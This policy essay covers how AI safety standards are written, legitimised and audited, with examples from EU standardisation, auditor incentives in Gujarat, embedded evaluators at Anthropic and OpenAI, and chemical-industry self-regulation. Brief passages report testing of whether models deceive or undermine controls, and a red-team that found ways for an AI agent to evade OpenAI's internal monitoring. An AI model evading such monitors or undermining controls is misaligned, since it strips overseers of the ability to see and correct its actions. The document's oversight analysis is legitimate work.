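Faster routes usually involve fewer people or leave things undecided. In October 2025, after the second missed deadline, CEN and CENELEC allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts and let a draft that passes its public enquiry skip the final vote. This could save several months. But without that vote, a country that accepted a draft at the enquiry on the understanding that the experts would fix a serious fault could not reject the result. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the openness of the process was already a concern in November.

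A text written in a hurry may also be unclear. The EU's code requires a company to divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret this requirement and provides a detailed checklist, but it appeared more than 15 months after the code. Until then, two companies could have divided responsibility quite differently and both believed they had followed the code.

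Even so, the code and this explanation together took about 25 months, 13 fewer than the text of EN 18286. Slow drafting can also produce unclear text, since a committee may choose a vague word because every country can accept it. A better safeguard is to test the text before making it binding. Three laboratories could run the draft dosing test on the same chatbot. If one passed the chatbot and two failed it, the experts would know the wording needed work. Such a trial might take a few months.

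Rushing a limit on AI help with biological weapons is riskier than rushing a rule on chatbot refunds, which a committee can correct later. But waiting for a better weapons limit would leave the public without a common one for three years, so it makes sense to publish a strict provisional limit early and set a date for reviewing it. ISO used a provisional format, called a publicly available specification, for AI in cars. This format needs less agreement than a full standard, but it can last up to six years, which is a very long time in AI.

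## Whose standards deserve to be obeyed?

Even a standard finished on time may give the people it affects no good reason to accept it. In 1970 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two such reasons. *Input legitimacy* depends on whether those people, or their chosen representatives, helped to make the rule. *Output legitimacy* depends on whether the rule serves the public. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on how fairly and openly the rule-makers work.

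A standard for the dosing chatbot would have input legitimacy if patients and nurses had a say in it, throughput legitimacy if the committee published its drafts and answered objections, and output legitimacy if fewer patients got dangerous advice. Schmidt argues that strong input legitimacy can make up for weak output legitimacy, and vice versa, but that a fair procedure can't make up for a harmful rule. However, a secretive or corrupt procedure can discredit a good rule.

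| Route | Who takes part | How they work | Results for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-led | Companies only | Mostly in private | Companies know the technology best but gain from loose limits |
| Government-led | Voters, indirectly, where elections are free | In the open for most binding US rules, in secret for the White House's framework on model releases | Governments can bind careless companies but may lack staff or serve political ends |
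| Multi-stakeholder | Anyone in principle, but few can afford it | By written rules and with public drafts, but in confidential meetings | Too early to tell in AI |

According to the table, industry bodies have the weakest claim to obedience based on participation, so they depend most on results. A standard that demonstrably prevented accidents would deserve some obedience whoever wrote it. But nobody can show that a standard prevents accidents until it has been in use for years, and for rare catastrophes perhaps not even then.

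### The objection from values

Some critics think that private bodies should not write AI standards at all, however good their results. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Standards for AI decide questions of value, such as how much risk or bias is acceptable.
2. Such decisions need public authority.
3. Private bodies lack public authority.
4. So private bodies should not make these decisions.

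The argument counts against ISO, CEN and CENELEC as well as industry bodies, because they are private organisations too.

### Is bias a technical question?

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a program that screens job applicants, 100 wearing blue shoes and 100 wearing red. Fifty of the blue group are qualified, but only 20 of the red. In each group, the program recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

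| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of the group recommended | 45% | 24% |
| Recommended applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The program is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures. But it recommends a much smaller share of the red group, and its recommendations of red applicants are less reliable. When one group has more qualified applicants than the other, no program can equalise all four measures. Engineers can calculate the trade-offs of each choice, but whoever picks the measure decides which people the errors will affect.

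The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, leaves the choice to the company that provides the system. According to Napolitano, the company must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set its tolerance for errors before testing. Setting the tolerance first is a safeguard because the company can't adjust it to fit the results. The company records its choices in a "bias profile" for the authorities, but job applicants have no right to see it. The committee has therefore left a value judgement to the company, which has even less public authority than the committee does.

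Many other clauses involve no serious question of value. The file format of a test report, for example, does not affect anyone's rights. The objection therefore applies to clauses that set limits or divide harm between people, not to standards as a whole.

### When do value decisions need public authority?

Engineers have made such judgements for a long time. The boiler code had to specify how much stronger than necessary a boiler should be, which is partly a decision about how much to spend on saving lives. Legislatures were content to adopt the engineers' answer.

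Two academics observe in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The report comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation accepts that experts can usefully supply technical details, but objects to leaving decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations.

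Everyone near a boiler, including its owner, wants it not to burst, so engineers mostly argue about cost. The choice between measures of bias, however, can help one group of applicants and hurt another. Those it hurts usually can't refuse to be screened, so the case for public authority is strong. It is weaker for a chatbot that handles refunds, since an unhappy customer can complain or shop elsewhere.

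### Can a private body borrow public authority?

A legislature can delegate some of its authority, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has explained how this works for harmonised standards. An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body.

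In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard is part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it. The judges relied on the European Commission's control over the process, from requesting the standard to citing it.

The European Commission described its control over the AI standards in a letter to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the requirements' level of detail. Even after the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the standard's legal effect.

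The Commission also acknowledged that officials may not interfere with a standard's technical content if it meets the law's requirements. This makes the Commission's check weaker when the law is vague. Officials can reject a standard that omits a legal duty, but if the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, they have little basis for rejecting a committee's choice of 90%, even though the public might want 99%.

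### Could legislators settle the values first?

A sensible reply to the objection is that elected politicians should decide the values and leave the methods to experts. A law could say that a hiring program must find qualified applicants at the same rate in every protected group, to within three percentage points. Politicians could write that law without understanding sampling or leaving engineers to choose between groups. Experts would then decide how many applicants to test and how to identify the qualified ones.

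For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 people about fairness in language models. The interviewees wrote or used AI standards, or worked for rival bodies. Many doubted that standards bodies were equipped to deal with questions of fairness, because their members have to argue on technical grounds. Others thought the bodies could offer technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

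Dividing the work this way is harder than it sounds, because choosing a method also involves value judgments. Suppose the experts define a qualified applicant as one who resembles people the employer promoted in the past. If managers used to overlook women, the program could pass the legal test and still put women at a disadvantage. Someone with authority over the values would need to check that definition too.

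Legislators, like committees, may prefer vague words to numbers. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a study of the draft AI Act by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that neither the law nor its standards were likely to answer the hardest political questions.

The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw have proposed another solution, summarised in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. When a digital standard provokes serious political disagreement, the European Commission would take charge and issue common specifications. Officials who answer to the European Parliament would then make the decision, but the Commission would still need technical experts to write the specifications.

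A more modest version would let the committee draft the text but require it to refer disputed choices to the Commission. JTC 21 could show how each measure of bias would affect job applicants, and the Commission could choose one in public. This would address most of the objection, which is a good reason to deny private bodies the final decision on some limits, but not to stop them from drafting.

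### Who is in the room?

A multi-stakeholder body could partly answer the objection by including the people its standards affect. JTC 21 tries to do this, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others from posts and conference pages. By January 2025 it had identified 143 people.

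| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group concluded that 55% of the people it found came from companies and consultancies. It could not confirm every membership, and the Commission put the total at more than 200. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, so a LinkedIn search may overstate their share.

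JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed members in March 2025 and got a different result. The Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If all 24 consultants in the first count had called themselves independent, the companies' share would have fallen to 38%. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients, so the public cannot tell which description is fairer.

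Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that seven people from seven countries had made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

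Still, companies do not always win. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for quality management. Other experts objected, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

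Small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups each have an EU-funded organisation to represent them. The four together receive about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, of which AI is a small part. None of them can vote on a draft, although the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management.

Wider participation also has a drawback. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. The researchers recommend small, continuing grants for academics and people from poorer countries, so that the same person can stay long enough to be useful. They also heard that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards bodies, so a committee can have many industry members and still lack the people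 who know most about frontier models.

### Must people pay to read the law?

Charging citizens to read a harmonised standard is hard to justify once it is part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on detecting nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the Court of Justice overturned the refusal because the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the bodies' commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

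The Commission accepts that it must now disclose any standard that the Official Journal has cited. This should include EN 18286 but not ISO/IEC 42001, which the Journal has not cited under the AI Act, so ISO can keep charging for it.

The ruling could weaken the standards bodies' finances. Corporate Europe Observatory cites 2023 figures showing that 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO standards, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC standards. A free European copy could reduce sales of the same text around the world. If the bodies made up the loss by raising membership fees, they would depend more on the companies that can afford the fees. Public money would avoid this, but governments could threaten to withdraw it.

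### The Ombudsman's decision

Readers of a finished standard can't tell who shaped it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, much as it does for the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

The Commission replied that it did not hold information on the experts' affiliations. It also argued that the rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but a weak one against disclosure, because a committee can publish who employs each member without removing anyone.

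In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the judges in the 2024 court ruling had considered only finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. Her letter is titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

Anjinho found no maladministration in a decision of 25 November, which the European Ombudsman announced two days later (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to involve civil society, and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho encouraged it to press the bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

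The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission's claim that it supervises the process properly, but it does not vindicate the secrecy of CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside its remit.

### The proposed reform

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists several problems with the existing system, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software.

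EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission hopes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and allow interim documents to support compliance until the full standard is finished. It would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and create online collections where anyone could read, for free, standards developed under EU law.

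The standards bodies would also have to publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies. Such a list would have made the LinkedIn search unnecessary, but it would settle the argument about consultants only if it also named their clients.

The Commission could also request standards from organisations other than the three official European bodies. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ expects this to bring in expertise and reduce delays, especially in software, where other organisations write many of the important standards. For AI, it could bring in specialists in testing models. But it could move work to a body where companies have more control, so the conditions for choosing these organisations matter a great deal.

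Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the regulation may come too late for most of the AI standards now in progress.

### Would other countries accept an American standard?

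At the June 2026 G7 summit, Demis Hassabis called for a US-led standards body, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his. Brookings considers the companies' concern about conflicting national rules legitimate, because such rules would make it harder to sell one product everywhere.

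Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let a body funded by American industry judge international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start.

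Allies have another reason to be cautious. Five days before the leaders and executives met at the summit, the US government issued the export-control directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline. A French hospital that relied on one of them would have lost it without any French official having a say. Allies might reasonably fear that Washington would use a standards body in the same way.

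Trade rules would not oblige other countries to accept standards set by an American body that admitted only a few invited allies. The World Trade Organization (WTO) encourages countries to base their regulations on international standards, but it treats a standards body as international only if the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join.

Brookings suggests learning from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted in financial markets. The task force has about 40 members, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. That record suggests a small group can write rules for the world if it controls something others need, as the United States does with the leading AI models. But if countries follow a standard because they fear exclusion, their compliance doesn't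 show that the standard is legitimate.

ISO and IEC have a broader membership. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42, the two bodies' joint AI committee, but more than 120 of the United Nations' 193 members had no part in it. Roberts and Ziosi also heard that delegations from poorer countries were smaller and often abstained.

Leaving poorer countries out of standard-setting can affect what a standard requires. If only rich countries wrote the test for a chatbot that advises on drug doses, they might draw all the questions from hospitals with electronic records and a full range of drugs. A clinic in rural Malawi could then buy a certified chatbot that regularly recommended drugs the clinic did not have.

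Countries also disagree about values. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign of discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. In Napolitano's example, the selection rates are 24% and 45%, a ratio of 53%, so the hiring program would trigger the warning. But one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

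Countries could still share testing methods while setting their own limits on risk. A French regulator could accept an American finding that a model doubles a novice's success at planning a biological attack, but decide that France will tolerate only half that increase. The regulator would need to see how the Americans ran the test, which is easier to arrange than agreement on how much danger is acceptable.

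## Who checks that a company meets the standard?

A French regulator can rely on an American test result only if it trusts whoever ran the test. Suppose one answer in the dosing chatbot's 3,000-question test recommends slightly more than the maximum safe dose. Under the clause set out earlier, the developer may not sell that version. But somebody has to decide that the answer counts as a failure and report it, and that person may have reasons not to.

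| Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker gains by overlooking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer (self-declaration) | The developer | Sales of the chatbot |
| A hired auditor | The developer | Next year's contract |
| An assigned auditor | A regulator or a shared fund | Little, unless the developer offers a bribe |
| A government inspector | The public | Little, though politicians may apply pressure |

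Self-declaration is the cheapest method, and it works well when other people can easily check the claim. For example, anyone can measure whether the AI label on a picture in China is large enough. It works less well for a claim that a medical dose is correct, because patients can't easily check it, and a developer that explains away one failure may never hear about it again.

An auditor hired by the developer may overlook a failure to keep the contract, despite the risk to its reputation. If the auditor earns $200,000 a year from the developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, overlooking the failure is worth $1 million. Losing its accreditation might cost the auditor $20 million, but if the chance of discovery is only 2%, the expected loss is $400,000. The auditor therefore gains by being lenient unless the chance of discovery exceeds 5%. An assigned auditor has no contract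 to lose, so even a small risk of discovery should keep it honest. A government inspector may also have the power to demand records or stop sales, whereas an auditor can usually only report its findings.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this reasoning in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit, and most hired and paid a private auditor to do it.

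Some auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh approval from the regulator every two years. They could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples.

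The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them kept the old system, while 233 plants, chosen at random, had a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
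- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal standard, often recording them just below the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

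The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of a bell curve to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

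### What carries over to AI

The same incentives probably apply in AI, because a company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. Accreditation may not be enough to prevent misreporting. The regulator in Gujarat had approved all the auditors, and they still misreported when the plants chose and paid them.

Repeat checks would work well for a product like the dosing chatbot. Suppose one laboratory reports no dangerous answers in 3,000 questions, and another finds nine in a new random sample of the same size. If both tested the same version in the same way, the chance of all nine failures falling in the second sample would be 1 in 512. A regulator would have good reason to question the first laboratory.

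Checking a frontier model for rare catastrophic risks is much harder. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and two engineers could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Evaluators of frontier models often have to interpret ambiguous evidence, so two honest evaluators may disagree. A fund can't pay them for accuracy if nobody knows the right answer. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, so random assignment would have few to draw from. And the plants feared a regulator that could shut them down, whereas an AI evaluator that finds a problem can usually only tell the company and, if its contract allows, the public.

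### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor needs criteria to apply, access to the evidence, the skill to understand it, independence from the company and the right to publish the findings. These depend on one another. Even a skilled, honest auditor can miss the file that matters if the company chooses which files to show, and buyers can't act on a finding that nobody is allowed to publish.

The newest arrangements mainly give outside evaluators better access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and many depend on the company's own controls as much as on the model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's,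 and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has given six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower rights to publish.

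A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, training and safety practices | Its findings, after any redactions |
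| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Its findings, after any redactions or delay |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The company's own tests for faults such as deception | A report on released models only, after any redactions |
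| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks and can examine only a handful of models. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce may publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

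Two of the restrictions could hide important findings. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research is not allowed to publish what employees tell it, such as that the company skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential.

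Giving reviewers more access also gives a company more to redact from their reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review.

METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing.

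Anthropic's reason is fair, since details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race between companies. But readers then have to take METR's judgement on trust, which makes its independence more important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

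Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they would matter less if another team could repeat METR's work. Gyges' objection about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisors away, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

Another conflict arises when a company pays its own evaluator, as Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages $200 million a year each, 20 times CAISI's annual budget. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble Gujarat's central fund. Transluce accepts no payment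 for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

### Audits against a company's own promises

Even an auditor with full access needs something to measure a company against. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Outsiders should provide second opinions like this, but this one depended on a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. An auditor could not make the same check on a company that had set no threshold.

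Audits that check companies against their own promises can penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to test every model before its staff use it, and tests nine out of ten. Another promises to test models "where appropriate" and tests three out of ten. An auditor would report that the first developer broke its promise, but could probably find no fault with the second. If customers looked only at the verdicts, they would choose the developer that tested less, and other companies would learn to promise less.

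ARI distinguishes checking whether a company follows its published framework (compliance) from checking whether that framework meets a federal minimum (adequacy). It would let private firms help with compliance checks but reserve adequacy checks for the government, because deciding what is safe enough is a matter of public policy.

ARI proposes that government examiners carry out all the examinations at first, because it finds no healthy market of private verifiers today. Later, each company would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. Eventually it would have one verifier it had chosen and another the government had assigned, and officials would still carry out some examinations themselves. Comparing the two verifiers' results would work much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. If the chosen verifier kept approving what the assigned one rejected, officials would know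 to investigate the chosen verifier.

Current laws do not go as far. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Auditors will be able to tell the public whether a developer kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were adequate, unless somebody agrees by then on a test that models must pass.

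The EU will have more criteria but fewer outside checks than many people expect. Under the AI Act, most makers of high-risk systems for hiring or credit will assess their own compliance. A medical device such as the triage assistant generally needs a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. The maker chooses and pays this body, as in Gujarat's old system, but the body may not also sell the maker advice. Makers of face-recognition systems need a notified body unless they fully apply harmonised standards, so they will face fewer outside checks once those standards are finished. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself.

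Even certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, who all apply the same standard under the supervision of accreditors, judge a company partly by thresholds it chose itself.

An outside check can still find faults without a common standard. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reports on three weeks of testing by two researchers. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and also found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers could tell that a missing monitor was a problem without an agreed pass mark, but they would have needed one to judge whether a working monitor caught enough.

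### Who counts as an auditor?

The White House accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises it for not defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough examination, and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work.

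Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so stricter rules could bring the firm business. That is a good reason to be wary of Desai's remedy, but anyone can check the criticism by reading the accord, which leaves these terms undefined.

A reasonable reply is that practice has to come before accreditation. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature. Methods for measuring loss of control are still unsettled, and companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An exam for auditors would have to test methods that don't yet exist. It might also favour large firms with experience of paperwork over the small research groups that understand the models. METR has been cautious about the word "auditing", and the undated post *Clarifying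 METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

Certifiers were already issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024 under general rules for their profession, and ISO published specific requirements for AI certifiers only in July 2025. But unlike today's evaluators of frontier models, those certifiers had an agreed standard to apply from the start.

The reply is convincing about evaluators' competence but much less so about their independence. It doesn't take a mature science of AI risk to forbid evaluators from owning shares in the companies they examine, make them disclose their other clients, or make them wait before taking a job at one of those companies. Goodfire shows why such rules matter. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire declined.

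Companies are writing some of the rules for their own assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas OpenAI wants assessors to test and seven principles it wants them to follow. One principle is that assessors should give OpenAI time to fix problems before they publish. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a fixed limit. Evaluators have begun to set terms too. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so that readers can see how much freedom it had.

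## Which kind of standard setting has reduced harm in other industries?

AI safety standards are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft and boilers have decades of records, and in some cases researchers have compared companies that followed a standard with companies that did not.

### What would count as evidence

A convincing study needs a comparison group and an outcome that matters, such as accidents or emissions. It must also rule out the possibility that the companies that joined were already safer. Suppose 100 careful plants have one accident a year between them, and 100 careless plants have five. If the careful plants all join an association that does nothing, its members will have one-fifth as many accidents as everyone else. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by choosing plants at random, but industries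 rarely agree to random selection.

Trade associations usually report progress only for their own members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members cut emissions of sulphur oxides by 45% from 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%. Neither figure is much evidence of the effect of the association's standards, because companies outside it may have done just as well or as badly.

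### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and in 1989 the American chemical makers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing their waste, for example, but let each company decide how much to cut. Each company assessed itself once a year, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

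In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic release reports that US law requires to study 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and type.

Members were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In King and Lenox's simpler analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought the programme was working.

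Later studies tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. They used *instrumental variables*, factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect the outcome at a particular plant. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) applied this method to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution from all the plants was falling by 4% a year.

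The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. They suggest that accidents cost a company money and managers can prevent many of them by paying attention, whereas cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment and brings the company little in return.

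The 69% estimate for accidents is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The estimate implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate of non-members. Members were larger and handled more dangerous chemicals, so a rate that high is possible, but the estimate depends heavily on the instrument being valid.

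### What outside certification changed

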